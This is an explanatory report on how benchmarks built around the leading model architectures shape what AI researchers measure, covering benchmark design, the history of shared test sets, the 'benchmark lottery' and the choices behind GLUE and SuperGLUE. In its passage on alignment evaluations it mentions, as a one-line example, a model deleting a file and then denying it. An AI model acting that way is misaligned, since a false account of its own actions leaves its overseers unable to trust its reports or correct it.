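# How benchmarks designed around existing models shape which AI capabilities researchers notice

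## What a benchmark consists of and how existing models can shape it

An AI benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. It consists of a set of items in a fixed format, a scoring rule and a procedure for running models on the items. Researchers use benchmarks to decide which methods work, companies use them to advertise, and safety teams use them to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The people who build benchmarks usually have the current leading kind of model in mind. They choose items, formats and scoring based on what it can take in, what it can produce and where it still fails, a practice called model-centric design in this report. Whether this practice distorts the picture of what AI systems can do depends a good deal on the details of the test.

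### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is a well-known collection of grade-school word problems. An invented item in its style reads, "A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 18.

The *task* is a description of what the model has to do, in this case solve multi-step arithmetic problems. The *items* are the question about the baker's rolls and a few thousand others like it. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) identifies a third component between the two, the instruction given to the people who produce the items. For a task described as classifying whether one sentence entails another, for example, workers might be told to mark whether sentence B would normally also fit a situation that sentence A describes well. The word "normally" can strongly affect their answers, but it does not come from the task description.

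The *response format* is the form an answer must take. The rolls problem could require a number in free text or the letter of one of four options. The *scoring rule* turns answers into points. Under exact matching, "18" earns the point, but "eighteen" earns it only if the marking script allows for it. The *running procedure* covers everything else, including the wording of the prompt, whether the model gets worked examples first, whether it may use a calculator, and how much text it may produce before it answers.

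A model's error rate on *n* benchmark items is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its correct answer, f(xᵢ) the model's answer, and ℓ equals 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) states that this rate is a fair estimate of how the model would do on new items of the same kind if the items are independent of the model, they are drawn at random from one population, and there are enough of them.

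People want to conclude more from a score than how a model will do on items of the same kind. They want to conclude, for example, that it can reason mathematically. That conclusion depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. It also gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. This distortion comes from designing the test for humans, not from designing it around existing models.

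### How shared test sets became the standard

Around 1960, several American laboratories were trying to make computers recognise handwriting, and each tested its methods on its own samples. Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport* how Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and used them to compare other people's methods. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, scored 19.6% on the new data. Highleyman later offered to mail the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, then trained it on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on the rest, which was probably the first documented split between training data and test data. Highleyman had called the collection incomplete and temporary, but it became the standard, largely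 because it was available.

The practice faded in the 1970s and returned in the late 1980s with government funding. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had lost patience with AI researchers' promises, and when it resumed funding speech and language work in the mid-1980s, it did so through "common tasks". According to *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018), these had a published task definition and evaluation plan, scoring software from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, shared training data, and test data that the organisers held back for periodic public evaluations. One early product was TIMIT, a speech collection in which 630 speakers each read ten sentences. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, a prototype was released on CD-ROM in December 1988. Researchers had complained about being tested twice a year, but they were soon testing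 themselves every hour.

Liberman also observes that when every program has to interpret the same ambiguous evidence, resolving the ambiguity becomes "a sort of gambling game", which rewards statistical methods. The common tasks therefore helped machine learning against the older approach, in which people wrote logical rules by hand. The weaknesses of the rule-based approach may also explain why machine learning won, since by Liberman's account people had tried it for about three decades and it had not worked. There is no comparison case in which DARPA funded the same researchers with a different kind of test, so the effect of the test format is hard to isolate.

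### The kinds of model

Almost every model relevant here is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples. A network's architecture is its basic design. At any given time, most researchers use the same design and its usual training method, which together are called the dominant architecture.

Convolutional networks dominated work on images in the 2010s. These networks slide small filters, each a grid of numbers a few pixels wide, across a picture. Each filter responds wherever its pattern appears, such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. For this benchmark, the network produces only a category label.

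Recurrent networks were long the standard tool for text. They process words one at a time and update a running summary. By the end of the rolls problem, the network retains the 4 and the 12 only in that summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, drops the running summary and computes, for each word, how much weight to give every other word in the passage. It was much easier to scale up because it handles all the words of a training text in parallel, and according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, this is why it quickly overtook recurrent networks.

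Two kinds of transformer suit very different tests. An encoder such as BERT (2018) learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. It turns a text into numbers rather than writing new text, so researchers add a small output layer and train it further on labelled examples of each task. This works well for choosing among options or marking a phrase in a passage. A generative language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next piece of a text and answers by writing, so a single model can attempt nearly any task that fits in a prompt.

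An agent is a generative model inside software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools. The model issues a command, gets the result back, and continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. An agent could solve the rolls problem with a two-line program, so it is doubtful that the problem still measures arithmetic.

### Four routes from the model to the test

According to Schlangen, designers of language benchmarks restrict a task until current methods can manage it, while keeping it hard enough to be interesting. The result might be the rolls question with four options for an encoder, or planning next week's baking from a bakery's sales records for an agent. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some items, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning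 Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a similar design for reasoning tests, which are text only, easy to grade, and short enough for an expert to finish in several hours. These figures don't show why designers chose these formats. A designer who considered only the budget might have chosen much the same test, because multiple-choice answers are cheap to mark whichever model gives them.

**Items.** Once every leading model passes a test, the test is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. Designers therefore look for headroom, a gap between the best current score and the human or maximum score. The simplest way to get it is to find out what current models fail at. Some designers do this systematically by using one particular model, called the adversary, to select hard items. In adversarial filtering, they remove items from an existing dataset if the adversary answers them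 easily. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new items until the adversary gets them wrong. Dynamic benchmarks renew their items in rounds against the latest models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress on dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

Selecting items this way breaks the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, because the items now depend on a model. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and the designer keeps only the 200 that the first model failed. The first model now scores zero by construction. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, it still scores about 80%, so two equally good models appear very different. If both models failed the same 200 items, both score zero and the selection favours neither. How much the selection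 distorts the comparison therefore depends on how far the models' errors overlap, which has to be measured.

Language models now help write and grade benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of benchmarks included items generated by a language model, and that 17.1% used a language model as a judge for at least part of the scoring. According to the Max Planck essay, models acting as judges tend to favour their own output. This bias hardly matters for the rolls problem, where 18 is the only correct answer, but it matters for essays, advice and open-ended research, which are the formats designers turn to once the easily graded ones saturate. Some benchmarks also use a second model to play a customer the tested model must deal with, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can change scores considerably.

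Schlangen observed that language benchmarks at that time supplied training material as well as a test, unlike intelligence tests, which measure people who already function outside the test. A benchmark score therefore showed how well a learning method could pick up a skill from one dataset. Benchmarks with several hundred thousand labelled examples suit methods that need that much data, while those with no training examples presuppose a model that has already learned from much of the internet.

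The conditions under which a benchmark is run also affect scores, though some matter more than others. Epoch AI varied the prompts and randomness settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and got averages between 74% and 80% for one model, a spread that chance could explain. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025. When engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, their system shut down any task that exceeded its allotted resources, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors that were mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

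Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a company lose some prestige on an ordinary leaderboard, but on a test for dangerous abilities it makes a model look safer than it is.

### Four claims

The suspicion that existing models shape the benchmarks used to test them combines four claims, and a person could accept the first and reject the other three.

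The *Construction* claim is that designers build benchmarks to fit the dominant architecture. Koch and Peterson argue from history that benchmarking helped deep learning crowd out its rivals, but the most direct evidence is what designers wrote about their choices, for instance when they introduced GLUE and SuperGLUE, two influential suites of language tests. The claim would be weaker if those documents showed that designers based their items on a theory of language or on practical needs, without regard to what current models could do. It would also be weaker if there were widely used benchmarks that the leading models of the day could not even attempt.

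The *Ranking* claim is that this fit changes which architecture looks best. One can test this by rebuilding the benchmark from different material and checking whether the order of the models changes. For image classification, the order mostly stays the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a reconstruction of ImageNet on which models scored about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. They also describe ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset on which six learning methods from the ImageNet years, trained from scratch, showed similar gains. These results are real evidence against the claim, but the six methods had already succeeded on ImageNet. The ImageNot comparison therefore couldn't show whether a design that was abandoned after doing badly on ImageNet would have done better on ImageNot.

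The *Attention* claim is about which abilities researchers study. Schlangen suggested in the slides for the same paper that tasks and datasets drive research, perhaps more than models do. If that is right, an ability that fits no convenient format may go unexamined for years. The claim would be weakened if researchers were working hard on abilities that no popular benchmark covered, or if scores on the popular tests predicted performance on neglected abilities, because the neglect would then hide little.

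The last claim, *Safety*, is that model-centric design leaves gaps in two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with large-scale harm, or carry it out itself. An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. The claim would be doubtful if existing tests already covered the dangers that experts worry about, if their results agreed with trials on human subjects and with real incidents, and if testing had already revealed the misbehaviour that users and investigators found in released models. Even a proven gap would support the claim only if model-centric design had caused it. For example, a public test on biological weapons may be missing because its questions would be dangerous to publish, whatever the models' architecture.

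## Arguments that a dominant architecture sets its own tests

Philosophers and sociologists of science have argued that a successful kind of model changes how researchers judge all models. Once most of a field works with one architecture, they say, researchers' idea of a fair test shifts towards conditions that suit that architecture, which increases its lead. Their evidence is mostly historical. It shows how this feedback loop could work, but shows less clearly that the loop, rather than the quality of the winning method, decided the outcome.

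### How a model type comes to set the standard

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) begins with "model types", broad families of methods such as deep learning (neural networks with many layers), decision trees, and support vector machines (which separate classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side). Researchers often see one family do very well on some problem, take this as a sign that it will do well on others, and concentrate on improving it.

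Researchers' commitment to deep learning affects which problems they choose. When Dotan and Milli were writing, deep learning was weak at reasoning about cause and effect, and other types of model were often better at it. These researchers tried to improve neural networks in that area instead of switching to other models. Their commitment also changes the resources available to everyone else. As deep learning spread, Google and Facebook built free software for it, and chip makers designed processors for its main calculations.

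The last step is to compare model types. Suppose method A is more accurate when both methods learn from 1,000 examples, and method B is more accurate when both learn from a million. The size of the training set then decides the winner. According to Dotan and Milli, deep learning usually behaves like method B, whether one varies the amount of data or computing power. A person who thinks a serious test needs a million examples has already partly chosen deep learning, and a person committed to method A has little reason to accept the test.

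Proponents of this argument mainly cite the annual ImageNet contest. Nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in those years was 25.8%. In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, lowered the error rate to 16.4%. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep learning models.

Dotan and Milli ask why AlexNet's victory mattered so much more than the four computer vision contests that Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had won with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. They suggest that the size of the ImageNet dataset is part of the answer. In 2010, PASCAL VOC, the better-established image contest, had 20 categories and 19,737 images, while ImageNet had 1,461,406 images, 74 times as many. Some researchers had seen no point in such a large collection when programs could not yet recognise one object well. After AlexNet, many came to believe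 that larger datasets and more computing would bring further progress. OpenAI researchers later estimated that the computing power used in the most important training runs had doubled every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

ImageNet's history supports the end of this argument better than the beginning. Its makers published it in 2009, when most vision researchers had little interest in neural networks, so they probably did not design it around deep learning. The researchers who treated it as a fair test mostly worked on other methods, which deep learning then outperformed. The case does support the view that researchers drew a very general lesson from one result, and that the lesson favored deep learning. They could have drawn a different one. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has proposed that researchers report accuracy relative to the amount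 of computation used, and a small model that needs little computation might rank much higher on that measure.

### From many approaches to one

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives benchmarking a larger role. It presents a history in three periods, based on archives, a count of publications, and interviews with 45 people, including officials who had brought formal testing into the field.

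From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, the leading researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to settle it. DARPA gave a few eminent people large grants with few conditions. Its managers sometimes lacked the expertise to assess the work, and one of them recalled judging presentations partly by how nervous the speaker seemed. The promised results did not arrive, and the funding stopped.

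The second period began with DARPA's common tasks. In the first speech contest, in 1987, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University faced a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly that year and clearly the next, against more teams. Accuracy became the main measure of success over the next two decades, but papers also often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could still impress reviewers. The leading theories also gave weight to simplicity and to efficient use of computers. Several families of method were about equally accurate, and each was popular for a time.

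The third period began with AlexNet. Its design resembled that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but graphics processors allowed its makers to train 60 million adjustable numbers, where LeNet had about 10,000. Koch and Peterson argue that when publication depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best model. Larger networks reliably scored higher, so researchers made them larger. Google and Facebook had the data and money for this and little reason to gamble on alternatives. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing was the easiest course because it guaranteed at least some improvement. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, in which a whole field pursues one method and judges it by one measure.

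To test this account, Koch and Peterson searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading publication venues for keywords belonging to five approaches, and estimated how fast new papers on each appeared between 1993 and 2018. The rate for deep learning began rising sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed flat. Koch and Peterson count this as a decline because the field as a whole was growing so quickly, which is fair as a description of each approach's share of attention. But they also write that deep learning grew "at the expense of" other research, and flat rates don't show that anyone abandoned the other methods. Newcomers may have chosen deep learning while the older groups carried on with their own work.

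The counts also don't isolate the effect of benchmarking from the effects of other changes in those years. Koch and Peterson describe the arrival of graphics processors, huge datasets and corporate money, and they say other model families could not exploit the processors and data to the same extent. A field with the same processors and data but no benchmarks would make a good comparison, but they do not have one.

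According to the 2024 subtitle of their paper, benchmarking "set the stage" for deep learning, which suggests a cause followed by its effect. A later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, instead describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks favoured deep learning because it was the most accurate method at large scale, and deep learning made benchmarks harder to do without. Nobody could look inside a large network and say why it worked, so peer reviewers and theorists had less to assess. This account is more plausible as history and closer to Dotan and Milli's, but it is harder to test because benchmarks and deep learning are each supposed to have strengthened the other.

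### The benchmark lottery

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) examined benchmark scores for signs that the choice of tests influenced them. They argue that a method needs luck as well as merit to succeed, because it has to suit whichever tasks the research community has accepted as standard.

Many evaluation suites rank models by their average score. If model A scores 90, 90 and 60 on three tasks and model B scores 80, 80 and 85, B leads by 81.7 to 80. If the designers had left out the third task, A would lead by 90 to 80.

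To see how often this happens, they took the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, and ranked the models again on subsets of the tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different top-three rankings. On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they examined individually.

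They also compared 32 image models on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which range from everyday photographs to medical scans and computer-generated scenes. Here they measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, τ = (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The correlation between a single task and the whole suite averaged about 0.60, so, leaving ties aside, a typical task put two models in the same order as the full suite about 80% of the time. Some tasks had a negative correlation, which means they tended to reverse the overall order. For seven learning methods on 46 Atari games, the average correlation was about 0.49, or agreement on roughly three pairs in four.

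These numbers are a good reason to distrust a narrow lead on a leaderboard, but they are much weaker evidence about architectures, because most of the SuperGLUE models and all the models on Long Range Arena were variants of the transformer. Six winners out of 55 candidates is also not many, given that each ranking ignored half the tasks. Showing whether the choice of tasks decided between the transformer and a rival design would require results from rivals that people had worked on just as hard.

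Dehghani and colleagues make one argument about architecture, which concerns GLUE, the suite that preceded SuperGLUE. Seven of GLUE's tasks require a model to relate two pieces of text, for instance by judging whether two questions mean the same thing. A transformer encoder can take in both texts at once and compare them word by word, which gives it an advantage that may have more to do with the tasks' format than with how well it represents language. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that with other, equally reasonable tasks, researchers might have put more effort into convolutional networks for text. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because they did not build the alternative suite.

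Dehghani and colleagues' account of why benchmarks persist, which they call community bias, is easier to confirm. Reviewers ask why a paper has no results on a well-known test, so the test becomes compulsory whether or not it suits the work. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models such as BERT, and all of them reported results on GLUE. A new approach must therefore compete immediately with methods that other people have tuned for years, often by reusing the settings, code and trained networks of earlier winners.

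Researchers might not do better if they chose their own tests. Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, has no agreed set of benchmarks, and Dehghani and colleagues complain that researchers in the field can pick a test to fit their model. Supporters of a losing architecture can also promote a test. A task that measures whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects became more popular after researchers used it to show an advantage of recurrent networks over transformers.

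### Ideas that need time

If benchmarks do hold back good ideas, the loss is work that nobody finished. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, describe this loss using exaptation, the biological term for a trait that evolved for one purpose becoming important for another. Small bones in the jaws of early mammals, for example, later became part of the middle ear. Similarly, graphics processors were developed for drawing images and later made deep learning practical. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. People can only find a second use for an idea if somebody keeps it alive in the meantime, and Lotfi and colleagues think fewer ideas survive when one rule determines what researchers can publish and fund.

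Their example from machine translation shows how this might work. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but for many years afterwards the best results came from statistical translation, which estimates likely translations from large collections of translated text. Its users had well-tuned systems and mature software, so anyone with a neural system had to introduce a new idea and catch up with all of that work at the same time. Neural translation began to win on the benchmarks only in the mid-2010s, when better computers, datasets and training methods let it catch up quickly. Lotfi and colleagues claim only that benchmarks can delay a change of method, and they acknowledge that the benchmarks eventually confirmed this one.

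Lotfi and colleagues also argue that safety is a different kind of problem from capability, because people have to work out among themselves what counts as aligned, interpretable or safe. Researchers hold conflicting ideas of alignment, and some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible under reasonable assumptions. By contrast, the rules of Go are fixed before the game starts, and whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is asking. Decades of use have also given people some confidence that better scores on capability tests reflect real progress. Lotfi and colleagues say no such record exists for measures like how often a model refuses harmful requests. If researchers optimise these measures anyway, they may settle on whichever definition someone happened to turn into a number first.

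The distinction is useful, but it doesn't match the division between dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations. Dangerous-capability evaluations belong mostly on the capability side, because whether a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen is a matter of fact, even though it is difficult and risky to check. Alignment evaluations are mixed. People can reasonably disagree about how obedient a model should be, but whether it deleted a file and then denied doing so is a matter of fact. Where the standards are in dispute, the disagreement has little to do with neural networks, since a rule-based system that gave medical advice would raise the same questions about whose values it should follow.

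### The case for benchmarks

Lotfi and colleagues summarise perhaps the best-known defence of benchmarking, by the statistician David Donoho. He attributes the field's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition. A student anywhere can download the leading method, run it on the same test as everyone else, and see whether a change improves the score. Nobody has to rebuild another laboratory's equipment or argue about whose examples are representative. Benjamin Recht, commenting on Donoho, accepts much of this but points out that machine learning researchers pursue goals on which they can make steady small improvements and ignore the rest.

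In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt agrees with most of the usual complaints about benchmarks and asks why they worked anyway. According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test data locked away because repeated use leads them to fit their models to its peculiarities, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and many of those researchers will have tested on it far more often than they reported.

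Models that did better on CIFAR-10 largely did better on ImageNet too, and the ImageNet order mostly held in the re-tests described earlier, even though by textbook standards the results should be close to worthless. Hardt concludes that people should take the ranking from a benchmark, and that the score itself means little outside it.

This is a serious reply to the lottery argument, since the choice of test matters less if most tests rank models in the same order. It does not entirely fit the weak correlations Dehghani and colleagues found among image tasks. This may be partly because their 32 models differed in training data and learning method as well as architecture, and their tasks included judging distances and reading medical images as well as naming objects.

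Hardt does not extend the defence to today's language models. Companies train them on large parts of the internet, so a model may do well because it has already seen similar questions. He compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam, and recommends training every model on the same practice material before the test. Hardt also uses results from voting theory to explain a problem with suites that combine many tasks. The more varied the tasks, the more the ranking depends on irrelevant changes, and adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. Hardt therefore largely agrees with Dehghani and colleagues about suites like SuperGLUE.

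### Did the better architecture simply win?

Deep learning, and later the transformer, may have become dominant simply because they worked better on tasks people wanted done. Under this simpler explanation, researchers then adopted large benchmarks because large problems had become solvable. Under either explanation, a method wins, people adopt it, money and tools follow, and its lead grows, so the broad history is not evidence for one over the other.

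The accounts differ on how a challenger should fare on tests that suited the established method. Challengers have often won, although they should lose if the established method determines the tests. The statistical speech system beat the rule-based one in 1987, AlexNet beat the established vision methods, and neural translation eventually won on benchmarks that had favoured its rival for years. I take these cases as settling that tests cannot protect a dominant architecture indefinitely.

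A dominant architecture may still be able to delay its successor, and the translation case shows how hard a delay is to measure. In 1997 researchers had far less computing power than neural translation turned out to need. If hardware was the real obstacle, the benchmarks delayed neural translation very little, but they may have delayed it considerably if a well-funded team could have built a competitive system several years before anyone did. Lotfi and colleagues do not estimate when such a system first became possible.

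Their examples are also a biased sample, because every delayed idea that anyone can name has recovered. They accept that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost for good, and compare the situation to protecting species before anyone knows which will prove essential. The comparison is a reasonable argument for funding a wider range of research, but it cannot show that benchmarks have already caused a serious loss.

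Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, argue that the only way to find out whether neglected approaches would do better is to put similar time and energy into them. Nobody is likely to do this at the scale of the largest language models, but they cite two smaller cases. In metric learning, where a model learns to judge how similar two things are, a decade of reported progress turned out to be very small once researchers allowed for the growth in computing power. In image recognition, convolutional networks became competitive with transformers on large datasets after researchers adopted some of the design improvements that had come with transformers. In both cases, people had credited a method with gains that came partly from other changes, but neither case shows a neglected architecture overtaking the leader.

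Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, makes the stronger claim that benchmarks gradually change what researchers mean by an ability. Researchers who measure learning by improvement on fixed tasks may stop asking whether a system can keep learning from its surroundings after its release. Kalaitzidis proposes that designers first define the ability, then work out what mechanism it requires, and then check whether a system without that mechanism could pass the test. He says researchers should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new situations at least as well as tests built his way. This kind of comparison is needed, but he demonstrates his method only by auditing a single research proposal.

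*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks companies highlight serve market positioning more than scientific measurement. Many of these benchmarks are presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover science and mathematics. Companies have a reason to advertise flattering results whatever architecture they use, so their choice of flattering tests is weak evidence that the architecture shaped those tests.

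The two explanations can both be right, because which method is better depends on the conditions of use. Deep learning may well be the better method for anyone with a million examples, and researchers may still have widened its lead by doing most of their comparisons at that scale. A clinic with 200 labelled scans and a company with a billion photographs could sensibly choose different methods, and a benchmark the size of ImageNet is a much better guide for the company.

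## What the designers of language benchmarks recorded about their choices

Benchmark designers usually publish a paper about how they built the benchmark, and they often list the tasks they considered and explain why they dropped some. These papers are therefore useful for assessing the Construction claim, that designers fit benchmarks to the dominant architecture. The papers behind the best-known language benchmarks show that designers consulted current models more and more closely between 2018 and 2025. The designers also gave many reasons for their choices that have little to do with any model, such as licences and the difficulty of marking.

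### GLUE and the two-sentence format

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a suite of nine English tasks with a public leaderboard. A model might have to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether one sentence follows from another. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) called the platform "model-agnostic" and accepted any method that could process both single sentences and sentence pairs and make the corresponding predictions for all nine tasks. Eight tasks require a category label, and the ninth requires a similarity score between 1 and 5.

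Some well-known language tests did not fit this format, so the designers converted them. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a model reads a question and a paragraph from Wikipedia and marks the words that answer the question. For GLUE, Wang and colleagues turned this into a task called QNLI, which pairs the question with each sentence of the paragraph. The model only has to classify whether the sentence contains the answer. If the answer is the date "1921", for example, the model has to label the sentence containing it "yes" rather than mark the date itself. QNLI is easier than the original because the model doesn't have to pick out the exact answer, but it is also harder because the answer may not be present and matching words are a less reliable clue, since the designers removed pairs with few words in common.

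The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in this invented example: "The vase did not fit in the box because it was too wide." Wang and colleagues turned such sentences into pairs by replacing the pronoun with each candidate. The task is to predict whether the original sentence implies the new one, for instance that the vase was too wide. Wang and colleagues warned that scores on this version, WNLI, do not correspond systematically to scores on the original challenge, because each candidate counts as a separate item. None of their baseline models beat the 65.1% that a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

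The two-sentence format later suited BERT very well, but GLUE's designers could not have chosen it for that reason. Their baselines were recurrent networks, the best of which scored 70.0. After GLUE's release, the developers of OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, both transformers, used it to showcase their models. If the winning models suit the test, that may be partly because their developers could see the test and adapt the models to it.

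GLUE's designers openly preferred one way of training. The benchmark's largest task had 393,000 training examples and its smallest had 634. Because some tasks had so little data, Wang and colleagues expected that training a separate model from scratch for each task would not be competitive. They wanted to encourage models that learn something general about language and reuse it. Any architecture could in principle do this, and transformers turned out to be extremely good at it.

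Existing methods also influenced how GLUE differed from its predecessors. An older suite, SentEval, accepted only models that turn each sentence into a list of numbers separately. GLUE's designers dropped that rule because models that compared sentences word by word were getting the best results in translation and question answering. They also contrasted GLUE with decaNLP, a suite that recasts ten different tasks as question answering. They wrote that GLUE rewards good performance on a limited set of tasks using methods similar to those already used for them, while decaNLP was more ambitious but less immediately practical. This is a fairly plain statement that GLUE was designed around existing models, even though it accepted more kinds of models than SentEval.

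GLUE's designers also wrote 1,100 labelled examples, organised around linguistic phenomena such as double negation, quantifiers and ellipsis, to diagnose what models got wrong. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, human experts scored 0.80 and the best baseline 0.28. By mid-2019 models had reached only 0.42, although the top GLUE score had by then passed the estimated human score. The diagnostic examples did not count towards a model's place on the leaderboard, because the designers had picked them by hand and did not expect them to reflect performance on ordinary text. A team could therefore lead the leaderboard with a model that did badly on the part of GLUE that came closest to a theory of language.

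### How SuperGLUE's designers chose its tasks

GLUE was a hard test for about a year. GPT scored 72.8 and BERT 80.2, and in early July 2019 the leading system scored 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for people without special training. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), a team that included most of GLUE's designers, decided that GLUE could no longer measure progress and built a harder suite, SuperGLUE.

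The SuperGLUE team asked language researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. A task had to test understanding of English text and be too hard for current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. This excluded tasks that needed specialist knowledge, such as those based on medical notes or scientific papers. A task also needed public training data, a licence that allowed redistribution, and an automatic score that agreed with human judgement. Some text-generation tasks failed the scoring requirement because the usual automatic measures count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, and a good answer can use different words.

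SuperGLUE's designers preferred simple input and output formats because they worried that an unusual format would lead people to build elaborate model architectures for one task instead of improving general methods. For this reason they rejected QuAC, in which a model answers a series of questions in a conversation. They also chose the reading test MultiRC partly because judging question-and-answer pairs was closer to the suite's other tasks than marking a phrase in a passage, the more popular format. SuperGLUE was still broader than GLUE, since it included whole paragraphs and several kinds of question answering.

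For each remaining task, the team trained a BERT-based model and collected answers from crowd workers, then dropped tasks that were too hard for the workers or too easy for BERT. Wang and colleagues published results for several of the tasks they left out:

| Excluded task | BERT | Human baseline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki (do two similarly worded sentences mean the same?) | 91.9 | 84 | accuracy, % |
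| Quora Insincere Questions (is a question insincere?) | 67.2 | 66.7 | F1 |
| Empathetic Reactions (how much distress does a text express?) | 0.55 | 0.35 | correlation |
| GAP (which name does a pronoun refer to?) | 91.0 | 94.9 | F1 |
| Query Well-Formedness (is a search question well formed?) | 82.3 | 88.4 | accuracy, % |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing (does a tag fit a phrase?) | 55.0 | 60.2 | F1 |

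F1 is a score that falls when a model raises false alarms or misses cases. The designers considered the remaining gap of about six points on Query Well-Formedness too small.

The table shows that a task can leave room for improvement without having headroom, which was measured as the distance between people and BERT. A correlation of 0.55 on the distress task is far from perfect, but crowd workers did worse, so the designers dropped the task for lack of headroom. This kind of selection is likely to exclude abilities that are hard for both BERT and briefly trained workers. The designers called their human baselines conservative and acknowledged that the results depended on the clarity of the instructions and the workers' effort. Some tasks may therefore have looked solved because the workers were confused or in a hurry.

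BERT served here as an adversary model for selecting whole tasks rather than single questions, which is a much milder form of selection. This lowered BERT's score, but not enough for weaker methods to overtake it. BERT averaged 69.0 on the finished suite, compared with 44.3 for a simple program that averages word representations and an estimated 89.8 for humans. If anything, the filter hid tasks on which BERT was strong. The simple task formats, however, favored BERT because they suited a pretrained encoder with a small output layer. Designing a benchmark around existing models can therefore both help and hurt the leading model, and the net effect on a rival architecture is hard to infer from the paper.

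SuperGLUE, the most prominent language suite, left out text generation, but the ability soon became central to the field. OpenAI released GPT-3, a very large model trained to continue text, in 2020, within about a year of SuperGLUE. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the Attention claim, which holds that the standard suites decide which abilities researchers work on and so implies that work on text generation would suffer from its absence.

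### Practical reasons and the critique of "general" benchmarks

Many of SuperGLUE's rules would make sense whichever architecture was leading. The designers turned down many medical datasets because access required permission and credentials. They required existing training data because a newly collected dataset might have undiscovered faults. They weighted tasks equally in the average because they had no fair way to choose different weights. A benchmark for hand-written logical rules would also have needed usable licences and an affordable way to mark the answers. Only the difficulty threshold and part of the preference for simple formats depended directly on what models could do.

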